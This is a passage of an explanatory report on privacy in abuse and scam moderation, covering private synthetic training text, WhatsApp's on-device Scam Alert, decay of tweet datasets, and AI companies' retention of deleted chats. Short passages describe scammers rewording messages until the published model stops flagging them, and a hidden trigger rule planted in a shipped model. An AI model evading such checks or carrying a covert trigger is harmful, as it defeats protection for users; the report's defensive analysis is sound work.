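Ponomareva and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, sorted privacy levels into three tiers in the 2025 version of a guide that appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in July 2026. They consider an ε of up to 1 strong, up to 10 reasonable, and anything higher weak or meaningless on its own. They report that values up to 10 are common in production, and that an ε of 1 or less is not yet practical when fine-tuning large models on complex text, despite the good results on film reviews. Google's classifier may therefore have had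 an ε well above 1.

### Generating private text by prompting alone

Fine-tuning a large model with noise takes a lot of computation and requires access to its parameters. In *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024) avoid this by adding privacy while the model generates text. They give an ordinary model a batch of prompts, each a request for text similar to one sensitive example. The model scores each possible next token for every prompt. The method limits these scores to between −c and c, averages them across the batch and picks a token at random, favouring those with high averages. It then adds the chosen token to all the prompts and repeats.

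Language models normally pick tokens at random anyway, and this randomness provides the privacy. But every token reveals a little more about the batch. With s prompts in a batch, r generated tokens and a temperature τ (higher values make the choice more random), the cost is

ρ = (r / 2) · (c / (s · τ))²

ε = ρ + √(4ρ · ln(1/δ))

Amin and colleagues generated good text with s = 250, c = 10, τ = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶. At those settings, ε is about 1.1 for 100 tokens per batch and about 3.5 for 1,000. Each sensitive example belongs to only one batch, so adding batches does not increase ε. A service with 10,000 reported messages would have 40 batches. At 20 tokens per message, it could generate about 200 synthetic messages with ε = 1.1 or 2,000 with ε = 3.5. A privately fine-tuned model can generate any number of messages without increasing ε.

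A refinement saves some of this privacy budget by using the prediction from a second prompt, which contains no sensitive data, whenever it is close enough to the private prediction. Checking whether the two agree uses privacy budget only when they differ. In highly structured records, as few as 20% of tokens had to come from the sensitive data. The savings would probably be smaller for abusive messages, because slang and coded insults are hard to predict from public text.

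Bie and Syed (2025), in *Generating synthetic data with differentially private LLM inference*, report that prompting works better than fine-tuning when data is scarce. They generated synthetic news articles from about 1,000 real examples and used 16 of the synthetic articles to show GPT-3 how to classify others. GPT-3 was 80.1% accurate with articles from prompting and 68.1% accurate with articles from private fine-tuning. With larger datasets, fine-tuning was clearly better, but that comparison favoured it because its generator had 8 billion parameters and the prompting method's had 2 billion.

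### Rare abuse can disappear

Suppose only one reported message uses "the lighthouse", the harassers' code for Dana's flat. A useful training set would include that message, but differential privacy limits how much any one message can change the synthetic data. If the synthetic data had a 0.1% chance of containing the code without that report, then with ε = 1 and a negligible δ, the report could raise the chance to at most 0.27%. Three reports could raise it to 2%. With seven or more, the guarantee no longer rules out the code appearing reliably, though the noise may still keep it out.

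Prompting has a similar limit. At Amin and colleagues' settings, one message in a batch of 250 can change the odds between two possible next words by at most 4%. If 25 messages all favour the same word, they can multiply its odds by up to 2.7, and if all 250 do, by up to about 22,000. The synthetic data therefore readily reproduces common forms of abuse, but may not include a new tactic until many people have reported it.

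This loss of variety comes from the privacy guarantee itself, so a better generator cannot remove it. If grooming makes up 0.01% of the data, it helps to generate more examples with that label, but they will only reflect what the generator has already learned about grooming. Kurakin and colleagues used balanced classes, so their experiments could not measure how much variety is lost.

Long conversations are another weak point. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, most research has generated texts of at most a few hundred tokens, and private synthetic texts tend to be shorter than real ones. Grooming that develops over several weeks would therefore be difficult to reproduce.

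### One person, many messages

A privacy guarantee for each message gives little protection to someone who appears in many messages, as Nora does. Ponomareva and colleagues say that example-level privacy has limited meaning in most real applications and recommend protecting everything a user contributed.

A service can guarantee privacy per user by limiting how many messages it uses from each user. If the limit is 20 and the target is ε = 10 per user, simple accounting allows only ε = 0.5 per message. More careful accounting can allow a larger ε per message, or the service can keep only one message per user. Either choice could weaken moderation, because a few persistent abusers may have sent a large share of the harmful examples.

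Messages also involve more than one user. The guide describes a method that assigns each message to its sender and all its recipients, then selects messages so that nobody exceeds the limit. This would protect Ana and Ben, but still not Maya, whom they only mention.

Ponomareva and colleagues recommend removing identifiers before private fine-tuning because facts that appear in several users' data get weaker protection, though removing identifiers is not enough on its own. They also recommend planting invented secrets, called canaries, in the training data and then trying to recover them from the model or the synthetic text. To test a user-level guarantee, the team repeats each canary at least as often as one user's data can appear. A successful attack establishes a lower bound on ε and can expose programming errors, but a failed one is much weaker evidence because a stronger attack might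 succeed.

### A language model with private pre-training

In Google's pipeline, the differential privacy guarantee does not cover the public text used to train the original language model. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that Google trained with DP-SGD from the beginning. Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

Google trained VaultGemma on 2,048 of its specialised AI chips. Each of the 100,000 training steps averaged gradients from about 518,000 sequences, to keep the noise small compared with what the model was learning. VaultGemma still performs far below newer models. It scored 11% on a trivia test, compared with 40% for Gemma 3, a non-private Google model of the same size, and 6% for the slightly larger GPT-2. Some of the gap with Gemma 3 may come from that model's other improvements, since VaultGemma uses the previous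 generation's training data.

Google prompted VaultGemma with the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and detected no cases where it reproduced the next 50. Earlier Gemma models all did so in some cases. But the formal privacy guarantee treats repeated text as separate sequences, and the training mixture included some documents up to seven times. For a short document that appeared seven times, adding the privacy loss for each copy gives ε = 14. In *VaultGemma*, the announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) state that the model can still reveal a fact that many sequences contain. They would prefer user-level privacy where the data clearly belongs to particular users.

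A moderation team could use VaultGemma as its generator, which would give both the public text and the user reports formal protection, but the artificial messages would probably be worse. Kurakin and colleagues first tried a generator with 1 billion parameters and found that a larger one significantly improved the classifiers.

### Starting from the policy instead

A service can avoid training on its users' messages by having a language model or paid writers produce examples from its written policy. For a rule against publishing private addresses, the model or writers might produce 500 violations and 500 harmless messages that mention an address. The service then needs no privacy guarantee for user reports, because none went into training. It can also train a classifier to enforce a new rule before anyone has broken it.

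The weakness of synthetic messages is that they may not resemble real ones. A writer who has only the policy may produce "Here is Dana's home address" but not a message that spells out a phone number as "oh double seven". Ponomareva and colleagues warn that without real data it can be hard to make good synthetic examples or judge their quality. A service would still need some real messages to test the classifier, and those would remain personal data.

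Their guide also covers a compromise called private evolution. A language model first writes candidate messages without using private data. The service then matches each real message to the most similar candidate, counts each match as a vote, and adds noise to the counts. The model rewrites the candidates with the most votes, and the process repeats. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend this method for datasets of fewer than 5,000 examples or for ε below 1. But it works poorly if the model was trained on little text about the subject, and the noise would hide a single vote for an unusual kind of abuse.

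OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model released in October 2025, needs no training by the service. It takes the service's policy and a message as input and reasons about whether the message breaks the rules. A team can change a rule by editing the policy, and can run the model on its own servers so that messages don't go to OpenAI. But even the smaller version has about 20 billion parameters, which makes it too large for most phones and expensive to run on every message on a large service. The policy also has to explain local meanings. The model couldn't work out from a general rule against threats that "the lighthouse" is Dana's flat. A moderator could add that explanation after seeing a report, and the model would apply it to the next message, before six more people had reported the same code.

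## WhatsApp's on-device scam warnings

WhatsApp's Scam Alert is an optional feature that warns users when a message from someone outside their contacts looks like a scam. Meta announced it on 12 August 2026 as a limited beta and began a wider release on 8 December. Meta has concentrated on protecting the privacy of the people who use the classifier, whereas Google's synthetic data protected the people whose messages were used for training.

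Suppose Leo gets a message from an unknown number: "Your parcel is on hold. Pay the £1.99 fee here." WhatsApp pauses the chat and shows him a warning that the sender can't see. According to *WhatsApp rolls out Scam Alerts to flag scam-like messages from non-contacts* (Pogorelec, 2026), Leo also learns where the sender is messaging from and whether he and the sender share any groups. He can then block or report the sender, or mark the chat as trusted.

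### Three flows of data

The technical overview that Meta published in August describes three uses of data, with very different privacy protections:

| Use | What happens | What Meta receives |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Meta trains the model on patterns from scam conversations that users reported | The reported messages |
| Classification | The phone scores messages from non-contacts | Nothing |
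| Measurement | The phone counts warnings and users' responses | Approximate totals across many users |

The model is small enough to run on a phone, so it can classify messages without a server. The app has already decrypted the message to display it, so the model can process the same text.

The measurement is an example of federated analytics, in which devices calculate statistics from their own data and a central system combines the results. Unlike federated learning, this doesn't train the model. The model stays the same until Meta trains and releases a new version, no matter how many warnings Leo sees.

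### How the phone sends its counts

Even a count could be sensitive if Meta could link it to Leo, since it would show that scammers were targeting him. The phone therefore sends its counts by an indirect route:

1. The phone adds up warnings and responses over a period, for example "two warnings today, one sender blocked". The individual records stay on the phone, which later deletes them.
2. At a random time when the phone is idle, it contacts Meta's server through another company's relay. The relay sees the phone's internet address but can't read the encrypted contents. Meta's server sees only the relay's address.
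3. The phone presents an anonymous credential, which proves that it is running WhatsApp without revealing whose phone it is. In a typical scheme, a server signs a disguised token and later recognises its own signature, but can't tell which phone received it.
4. The phone checks the proposed ε, δ and minimum group size against limits built into the app. If the protection is too weak, it sends nothing.
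5. The phone connects to a trusted execution environment (TEE), isolated hardware designed to hide its memory from whoever operates it. The hardware provides a signed fingerprint of the code it is running, and the phone looks for that fingerprint in a public log. If the code doesn't match, the phone again sends nothing.
6. Software inside the TEE adds the counts to running totals and discards each phone's contribution. It withholds totals with too few contributors, adds random noise to the others and sends the results to WhatsApp.

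The noise hardly affects a large total. Suppose each phone can contribute at most five warnings and ε = 1. A standard method would add noise with a standard deviation of about 7, so WhatsApp might receive a total of 10,405 when the true count is 10,412. The noise would be no larger for ten million warnings.

Meta gives no ε, δ or minimum group size for Scam Alert, but it says the app will show users these settings and has promised a white paper on the design. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying system. An earlier version of the paper, *Federated Analytics in Practice* (2024), describes a deployment on nearly 100 million Android phones and tests with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸. Scam Alert may use weaker or stronger settings. Meta says it limits the number and timing of releases to stay within an overall privacy budget, but an outsider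 would also need to know how long that budget lasts to judge the protection.

Meta calls the last step "secure aggregation", but it doesn't use the cryptographic masks described earlier. The software in the TEE processes each phone's unmasked counts, so users have to trust the hardware and the published code. Meta acknowledges that a TEE's protection is "not absolute". An attacker who broke into the TEE would find counts rather than messages, and the relay makes it hard to send a chosen person's counts to a compromised machine.

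### What the counts cannot measure

Meta wants to use the counts to measure whether the model catches real scams and how often it raises false alarms. For example, WhatsApp might show 10,000 warnings, after which users block or report 6,000 senders and mark 1,000 chats as trusted. Users would then have judged 1,000 of the 7,000 warnings they responded to, or about 14%, to be wrong.

This is an estimate of the model's precision, not its false positive rate, because the phones don't report how many harmless messages they checked. The estimate also depends on users judging chats correctly. Someone who believes a scammer will mark the chat as trusted, which makes a correct warning look like a false alarm.

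Scams that the model misses produce no warning, so these counts can't be used to measure the model's recall either. Meta could learn about some missed scams from ordinary user reports. GeekRadar's *WhatsApp starts flagging suspicious chats on your phone* (2026) points out that the published design doesn't show how often the feature spots a real scam.

### Sending everyone the same model

WhatsApp downloads the model separately from the app so that Meta can respond to new scams without an app update. This could also allow someone to target an individual user. A company insider, or a government that could compel Meta to help, might send Dana's phone a version that labelled messages from a particular journalist as scams. Another version might flag messages that mentioned a particular protest. If only Dana's phone had that version, someone could tell from an accurate count of its warnings whether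 a stranger had mentioned the protest to her.

To prevent this, Meta makes a public record of every version before any phone can use it:

1. Meta calculates a hash of each model file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It lists these hashes in a document called a manifest.
2. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, signs the manifest's own hash with a key that Meta doesn't hold.
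3. The signed hash enters a public ledger, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones.
4. The phone downloads the files and checks the signature, the ledger entry and the hash of every file. If any check fails, it refuses to load the model.

The download request goes through a relay and contains nothing that identifies Dana, so the server can't pick out her phone. When Meta tests several versions at once, each phone assigns itself to a group at random. Each group must reach a minimum size, and Meta can enlarge a group but not shrink it. The TEE also withholds counts from very small groups.

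A public ledger lets people discover a special version of the model, but somebody still has to notice it. The hash doesn't show how a model behaves, so Meta says it also publishes the model's parameters for researchers to examine. Meta could still send everyone the same model with a hidden rule that reacts only to "the lighthouse", and ordinary tests would probably miss it. Users also depend on the app to carry out the checks, although researchers can inspect the app.

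### Reported messages as training data

None of these measures protects the people whose messages Meta used to develop the model. According to WhatsApp's *How to block and report someone*, when a user reports a sender or group, WhatsApp receives the last five messages the user got from them. It also receives the sender's or group's ID and the time and type of the messages, and it doesn't notify the senders.

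These five messages are far fewer than the 30 that Meta may review after a report on Messenger, and they don't include the reporter's own replies. But they can still contain a lot of personal data. A scammer may address the victim by name, repeat her account number or pretend to be her son. If the report concerns a group, some of the messages may come from members who did nothing wrong.

Meta says it trained the model on "patterns observed in scam conversations" from these reports. This could mean that Meta trained on the reported text itself or used it to write artificial examples. The overview describes no differential privacy or removal of identifiers at this stage. The noise in the measurement system limits what the warning totals reveal about a phone, but it doesn't limit what the model reveals about a report.

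Letting outsiders inspect the model also makes membership inference easier, because anyone with the model files can calculate unlimited exact scores, and Meta can't add noise to them on a server. A small model trained on mass-produced scams may retain little about any one person, but Meta reports no test of this. Training with DP-SGD or on private synthetic text would limit what the published parameters could reveal.

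Scammers can use the files too, testing different wordings of a message until the model stops flagging it. Meta plans to include methods of systematically evading the model in its bug bounty programme, which pays outside researchers for finding flaws.

### Whose consent a trusted chat needs

Meta can also collect examples of the model's mistakes. Suppose Grace, a letting agent whose number Leo hasn't saved, asks him to pay a deposit that afternoon. Scam Alert flags the chat, and Leo marks it as trusted. WhatsApp removes the warning, never flags that chat again and gives him the option to share the last five messages he received.

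Grace wrote all five messages. They might include her bank details, or an apology for missing a viewing because her father was in hospital. Leo has agreed to share them, but Meta describes no step that asks for Grace's consent or tells her, and she can't see the warning that led to the request.

Leo could always have shown the messages to someone else, so sharing them doesn't break the encryption. His agreement can't count as Grace's consent under the GDPR, though, so Meta would need another legal basis for using her personal data. Reporting a sender raises the same problem, but the reporter can at least claim to need protection from that person, whereas Leo is sharing Grace's messages because he thinks she did nothing wrong.

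Grace's messages are valuable for training because they resemble a scam but are harmless. Ambiguous examples like these also leaked most in Hughes and colleagues' experiments. The phone could reduce the risk by masking names and account numbers before Leo shares anything, though it would miss some.

A trusted chat can still be a scam. A victim might share a scammer's messages believing they are genuine, and a scammer could share them deliberately from fake accounts. Meta would have to check the labels before training on them, which probably means that a reviewer or another model would read Grace's messages.

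### Federated learning in Google Messages

Google Messages, a texting app for Android phones, uses federated learning for some features but describes a different system for detecting spam.

| | WhatsApp Scam Alert | Google spam protection | Google Messages suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | On the phone | On the phone, with some checks by Google | On the phone |
| How users' data improves it | Reports and shared chats | Signals from some unencrypted messages, and spam information sent to Google | Federated learning with secure aggregation |
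| Default setting | Off | On | On |

The suggestions include Smart Reply, which proposes short answers to a message. Google combines each phone's model changes with those from thousands of others and says the result can't reveal anyone's conversations. Secure aggregation alone can't guarantee that, and Google's explanation doesn't mention added noise.

Smart Reply and next-word prediction can both use what a person sends as the label, but scam detection usually relies on reports or reviewers for labels.

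Spam protection in Google Messages runs models on the phone to look for known patterns, but it also sends some data to Google. If a message contains a link, the app uploads the link for checking. Google may also briefly process the contents of unencrypted messages and use the resulting signals to train its models. This mainly affects ordinary text messages, because chats between Google Messages users are end-to-end encrypted when they use RCS, a newer texting standard.

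Users can tell Google and mobile operators that a message is spam, or that the app flagged it by mistake. Depending on the user's settings, Google also receives "spam information" to improve its protection. Google doesn't explain whether this includes the full text of reported messages or whether it trains on that text. It temporarily stores the phone numbers of strangers who message the user. Google says it doesn't keep the user's own name or number, but the strangers' numbers are also personal data.

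### Criticism and the December release

Scam Alert checks only messages from unknown senders, so many scams go unchecked. Notebookcheck argues that the most dangerous scams come from people already in a user's contacts. If a criminal takes over a relative's account and asks for money, the user may get no warning. Many scams also start on another platform before moving to a private chat, according to Malwarebytes' *WhatsApp is testing a new warning for scam messages* (2026). By then the victim may have saved the scammer as a contact. Checking every chat would catch more of these scams, but the model would also process far more private conversation and raise more false alarms between friends.

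Some privacy advocates object to scanning messages on phones. In *For a future with privacy, not mass surveillance, Germany must stand firmly*, Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messenger Signal, opposes an EU proposal to require such scanning. Whittaker was not writing about Scam Alert, which is optional and reports nothing to the authorities. But Scam Alert puts a classifier inside an encrypted messaging app, and a government could later demand that a company use such a classifier to look for other material and report what it finds. The public ledger might expose such a change but couldn't stop the company from complying.

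The December release covers iPhones and Android phones in countries where English is widely spoken, and more languages are planned for 2027. Starks (2026), in *Meta debuts WhatsApp scam alerts, powered by machine learning*, describes the feature as fully rolled out, but WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp announces Scam Alert on Android and iOS* (2026) says some users may have to wait weeks.

Before the beta, Meta gave outside security researchers an early version of the app to confirm that no message content left the phone. It also arranged for machine learning specialists to receive the model's parameters and check that it detected only scams. Meta describes these reviews but not their results, and neither covered whether the model reveals the reports used to train it.

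## Deleting posts and conversations from stored training data

Limiting what a model reveals doesn't delete the messages stored in its training data. Whether deletion works depends on who holds copies of a message and what their rules allow them to keep.

### Datasets that lose deleted tweets

Much of the research on detecting hate speech uses posts from Twitter, now called X. Twitter's rules let researchers publish large collections only as tweet IDs, the unique number for each tweet, alongside their own labels. Anyone who wanted the text had to request it from Twitter using the IDs. *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets* (Zubiaga, 2017) describes an exception for up to 50,000 tweets a day. Twitter later cut this limit to 500, according to *Nonrandom Tweet Mortality and Data Access Restrictions* (Küpfer, 2024).

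Suppose Ben tweets an insult at Dana, and researchers add the tweet's ID to a dataset with the label "abusive". If Ben deletes the tweet, Twitter returns nothing for that ID, so anyone who later rebuilds the dataset won't get the tweet. This happens even if Ben doesn't know that the dataset exists. The tweet is also missing if he closes his account or makes it private, or if Twitter suspends him.

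Deleting a post from a platform protects it only from future downloads, because a team that already has the text can keep it. TikTok tries to address this by requiring researchers who use its data service to refresh their datasets at least every 15 days and remove posts that are no longer available.

### Hateful posts disappear faster

In 2016, Zubiaga rebuilt 30 tweet datasets about events such as elections, disasters and the Super Bowl. Of the 147 million tweets, 81.4% were still available, and their wording was still largely representative of the original datasets.

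Datasets about abuse and extremism lose more of their posts than other datasets do. *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* (Elmas, 2023) checked which tweets on various topics from a public archive were still online in October 2021. Küpfer sampled 16 datasets from political science papers, six of them on sensitive subjects such as hate speech, terrorism and disinformation. Two other studies looked at harmful and harmless tweets within the same datasets. *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021) rebuilt one large dataset, and *The End of the Rehydration Era* (Assenmacher, Sen and colleagues) rebuilt 12.

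| Study | Comparison group still available | Harmful or sensitive tweets still available |
|---|---|---|
| Elmas | 61% (random tweets from 2020) | 15% (the QAnon conspiracy theory) |
| Küpfer | 78% (non-sensitive datasets) | 36% (sensitive datasets) |
| Menini and colleagues | 55% (not abusive) | 39% (abusive) |
| Assenmacher and colleagues, median | 69% (all tweets) | 54% (harmful tweets) |

Age doesn't explain Küpfer's result, because the papers in both groups dated from 2020 on average. The QAnon figure is an extreme case, since in January 2021 Twitter suspended 70,000 accounts that promoted the theory. The pattern also didn't hold within controversial topics, where Elmas found that potentially harmful tweets survived about as often as the others, perhaps because suspensions removed everything an account had posted.

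Many of the missing tweets came from suspended users. Evans, Moniz and Coheur (2024), in *A Study on Bias Detection and Classification in Natural Language Processing*, checked about 127,000 tweets from three hate speech and abuse datasets and could not retrieve 46% of them. Of those, 47% were missing because someone had deleted the tweet or the account, 43% came from suspended users and 10% from private accounts. Sharing only tweet IDs therefore respects people's decisions to delete, but it also removes the abuse that moderators caught, which a classifier most needs to learn from.

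One of the datasets that Evans and colleagues used lost almost all of its racist tweets within about a year. It originally had 16,907 tweets labelled as racist, sexist or neither. According to *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction* (2018), about 4% of the hateful tweets were unavailable. A year later, Bodapati, Gella and colleagues could retrieve only 17 of the 1,970 racist tweets, but 86% of the sexist ones (*Neural Word Decomposition Models for Abusive Language Detection*, 2019). Evans and colleagues found 12 of the racist tweets. Suspended users had written 1,920 of the missing ones, and users had deleted only 38 themselves. Evans and colleagues dropped the racism category and used the dataset only for sexism.

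Tweets that disappear can also return. Assenmacher and colleagues rebuilt their datasets in early 2022 and again in March 2023. In between, 11,859 tweets disappeared and 5,343 came back, possibly because Twitter had lifted some suspensions. Two teams that start from the same list of IDs can therefore end up with different training data if they collect the tweets at different times.

### How missing tweets change a classifier

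The dataset that Menini and colleagues rebuilt lost abusive tweets faster than harmless ones, so the abusive share fell from 32% to 25%:

| | Original | Retrieved in 2019 | Share retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 31,985 | 12,357 | 38.6% |
| Not abusive | 67,814 | 37,091 | 54.7% |

A classifier trained on the remaining tweets will tend to give lower abuse scores. In an invented example, 100 of the original tweets contain the word "rat", and 55 of those are abusive. A simple model that scores a word by the share of tweets containing it that are abusive gives "rat" 0.55. If these tweets disappear at the average rates, about 21 abusive and 25 harmless ones remain, and the score falls to 0.46. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier stops flagging the word, although people use it as they did before.

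More generally, if deletion is random within each class,

new odds = old odds × (share of abusive tweets kept / share of harmless tweets kept)

where the odds are the score divided by one minus the score. Here the ratio is 0.386/0.547, or 0.71, so an old score of 0.50 becomes 0.41. The team could correct for this by lowering the threshold to 0.41 or by giving each remaining abusive tweet 1.42 times the weight of a harmless one.

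Neither correction works if the missing tweets differ from those that remain. Restoring the racism category to its original size would require counting each of its 12 surviving tweets 164 times. The classifier would still have only 12 examples of racism to learn from, and repeating them so often would make membership inference easier.

Uneven deletion also distorts test results. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of abusive tweets and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. Its precision would be 79% on the original dataset and 73% on the rebuilt one, even if its error rates stayed the same. A newer classifier could therefore look worse than an older one only because its developers tested it later.

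These calculations are theoretical, and Assenmacher and colleagues leave the actual effect on trained classifiers to future research. The closest evidence comes from Küpfer, who tried to repeat a study of violent tweets around the 2020 US election. Only 35,552 of 215,923 tweets (16%) were still available. The original study had found that violent tweets targeted women in politics more than men, but in the remaining tweets the difference was close to zero.

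Deleting one message can also change the meaning of another. Menini and colleagues had crowd workers label 8,018 tweets twice, with and without the tweets that came before them. The workers labelled 1,472 as abusive when they read each tweet alone, but 800 when they also read the earlier tweets. If Ana deletes her half of a joking exchange with Ben, a reviewer who later reads his reply alone may label it as abuse.

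### Copies that outlast the original

Only 8 of the 26 abusive-language datasets that Assenmacher and colleagues reviewed contained only IDs. Most of the others included the text, often with usernames and links replaced. Evans and colleagues suggest that researchers should prefer to share text so that their datasets don't shrink as posts are deleted. But an insult that a user deleted would then stay in every copy, along with anything it revealed about other people.

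Assenmacher and colleagues recommend releasing the full text only to researchers who agree not to pass it on or contact the people in it. They also suggest removing personal details and keeping the dataset in a single secure archive. A single archive would also give Dana one place to send a deletion request, though deleting posts there wouldn't remove them from copies people had already downloaded.

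Withdrawing a dataset may encourage people to make new copies. An employee of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, published one million posts from Bluesky and removed them within hours after users objected. Other people then released collections of two million, eight million and 298 million posts, according to 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now*. The description of the two-million-post collection lists research on content moderation as a possible use. Commenters complained that this collection broke Bluesky's developer guidelines, which require services to have a way of deleting content at a user's request.

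The best evidence on withdrawn datasets comes from image recognition. DukeMTMC contained surveillance footage of people on a university campus who had not consented to its use. The dataset was withdrawn on 2 June 2019, but *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) reports that people could still download it and its derivatives. That same month, Microsoft removed MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of faces, from its website. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) reports that a research group at Imperial College London still offered a cleaned version and face recognition models trained on it. Papers published months after the withdrawals used the two datasets hundreds of times, according to *Automating Ambiguity* (2022).

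*A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) describes research that traced six popular datasets still in use after their withdrawal. This was often partly because users did not learn that a dataset had been withdrawn or why. The guide also warns that a withdrawn dataset can remain inside other datasets.

Moderation researchers also combine datasets. Evans and colleagues merged nine collections, replaced usernames with markers and converted everything to one format. If a merged file no longer includes the tweet IDs, its owner can find Ben's insult only by searching for the words, which might miss an edited version. To honour deletion requests, a service therefore needs to keep a link from every copy, including scrubbed or paraphrased ones, to the original message.

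### What AI companies keep after a user deletes a chat

A company that runs an AI assistant stores users' conversations on its own systems, so its policies largely determine how long it keeps them. Suppose Dana pastes threats she has received into Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and asks whether to go to the police. An automated safety system wrongly flags the chat as a violation, and Dana deletes it that evening.

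The retention periods below come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers its consumer products, and OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat after the user deletes it | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Flagged chat | Up to 2 years | No period given |
| Safety classifier's scores for a flagged chat | Up to 7 years | No period given |
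| Chat that the user allows for training | Up to 5 years, de-identified | No period given |

Anthropic describes no way for a user to shorten the two-year or seven-year period by deleting a flagged chat, so it could keep Dana's text for two years and the score alone for another five. If the score were still linked to her account after the text was deleted, it would suggest that she had broken the rules, but Anthropic would no longer have the conversation that could show otherwise.

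OpenAI makes an exception to its 30-day limit for "legal or security reasons". This could cover flagged chats, but OpenAI doesn't confirm that in its statement or set a maximum retention period.

Giving feedback can also extend storage. If Dana clicks the thumbs-down button because Claude refused to help, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. Anthropic separates the feedback from her user ID before using it, but the threats she pasted may still contain her name and address.

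Flagged chats can become training data for safety models. An archived version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* promises not to train on users' conversations, with exceptions that include chats flagged for safety review. Anthropic may use those chats to train models for its Trust and Safety team, which enforces its rules. That wording appears to predate Anthropic's 2025 changes to its consumer training terms, but the May 2026 policy, as recorded in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy* (2026), still lists a safety-review exception to the training opt-out. Anthropic also says it won't use deleted chats to train future models, but it is unclear whether this promise covers flagged chats and safety classifiers. OpenAI says consumers can choose whether their chats help improve ChatGPT, but its statement doesn't mention training safety models on flagged chats.

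Anthropic has introduced a minimum storage period of 30 days for all traffic on its most capable ("Mythos-class") models, including traffic through other companies' platforms, according to a company support article quoted in the forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. Anthropic says it will not use this data to train new Claude models or for anything unrelated to safety, which seems to leave room for training safety classifiers. It says it will delete the data after 30 days "in almost all cases", but one commenter in the thread objected that "almost" sets no upper limit.

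### The order to preserve deleted ChatGPT conversations

A court can override a company's deletion policy. The New York Times and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls would be especially likely to delete their chats or use temporary ones (Belanger, 2025, *OpenAI will stop saving most ChatGPT users’ deleted chats*). In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), Wang wanted to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence. Küpfer found the same problem with tweets, where the missing records differed from those that remained.

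The order covered users of ChatGPT's free, Plus, Pro and Team versions, and most businesses that used OpenAI's models through its programming interface. It excluded ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, as well as businesses with contracts under which OpenAI never stored their data. Most individual users could not get such a contract. OpenAI kept the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access.

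OpenAI fought the order and lost, but in October 2025 it reached an agreement with the publishers. Wang then ended the general duty to preserve new chats, effective 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to continue preserving outputs from certain accounts. OpenAI says the stored data dates from April to September 2025, so it may still have a copy of a chat that a user deleted that June, expecting it to disappear within 30 days.

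In July 2026 the publishers suing OpenAI asked the court to punish it for allegedly deleting conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They also allege that OpenAI had built an internal collection of about 78 million de-identified chats before the lawsuit began, as Sizov (2026) reports in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*. If so, users who deleted a chat might have been unable to get it removed from that collection, because de-identification makes it harder to find one person's conversations. In early November 2026 the parties were still waiting for a ruling that could decide the case without a trial, according to Rijo's (2026) *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

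### Abusers who erase evidence and users wrongly flagged

Companies have good reasons not to let users erase everything immediately. Elmas cites earlier research showing that political trolls often delete all their tweets and reset their profiles to hide what they did. A scammer could do the same with an AI assistant, deleting each chat as soon as it had produced a usable script. If the company kept nothing, it might never connect the scammer's accounts, and it would lose examples of the behaviour its safety classifier is meant to detect.

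People like Dana bear most of the burden, because Anthropic keeps a chat longer when an automated system flags it, whether or not a person has confirmed the violation. If violations are rare, most flagged chats could be harmless even with a false positive rate of 1%, as in the grooming example. Many of these harmless chats would probably be about violence, abuse or self-harm, since a classifier is most likely to mistake discussion of those subjects for real violations.

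Human review could reduce this harm if the company returned wrongly flagged chats to the ordinary 30-day deletion schedule. Reviewers would have to read some very private conversations, but the company would no longer keep the wrongly flagged ones for years. It might still want to keep them as training examples, even though a leak could expose the people it had misjudged.

Keeping flagged chats longer can also bias the next classifier. If the old classifier misses a scammer's chat and the scammer deletes it, the company erases it within about 30 days but keeps flagged chats for up to two years. A new classifier trained on the stored chats would then have many examples of the scams the old one caught and few of those it missed.

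Anthropic says that even after a user deletes a chat, the data will remain in models the company has already trained and in training runs that are under way.

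## Retraining a moderation classifier after a deletion request

A service usually has to retrain its models to remove the effect of a deleted message they were trained on. Suppose Dana closes her account on a messaging service and asks it to erase everything she wrote. The service's classifier was trained on 125,000 labelled messages, of which 10,000 (8%) are harmful. Dana often reported harassment, and her reports included some of her own replies. Twelve of those replies are in the training set, three in the validation set and two in the test set.

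### Everything her messages affected

| Where | What depends on Dana's messages | What the service has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | Twelve replies, their labels, and any scrubbed or paraphrased copies | Delete them |
| Classifier | Its parameters | Retrain it |
| Threshold | The balance between missed abuse and false alarms, tuned partly on three of her replies | Recalculate it |
| Smaller model for phones | Parameters trained to copy the classifier's scores | Retrain it after the classifier |
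| Newer labels | Labels that the classifier gave to other people's messages | Replace them, or accept a faint trace |
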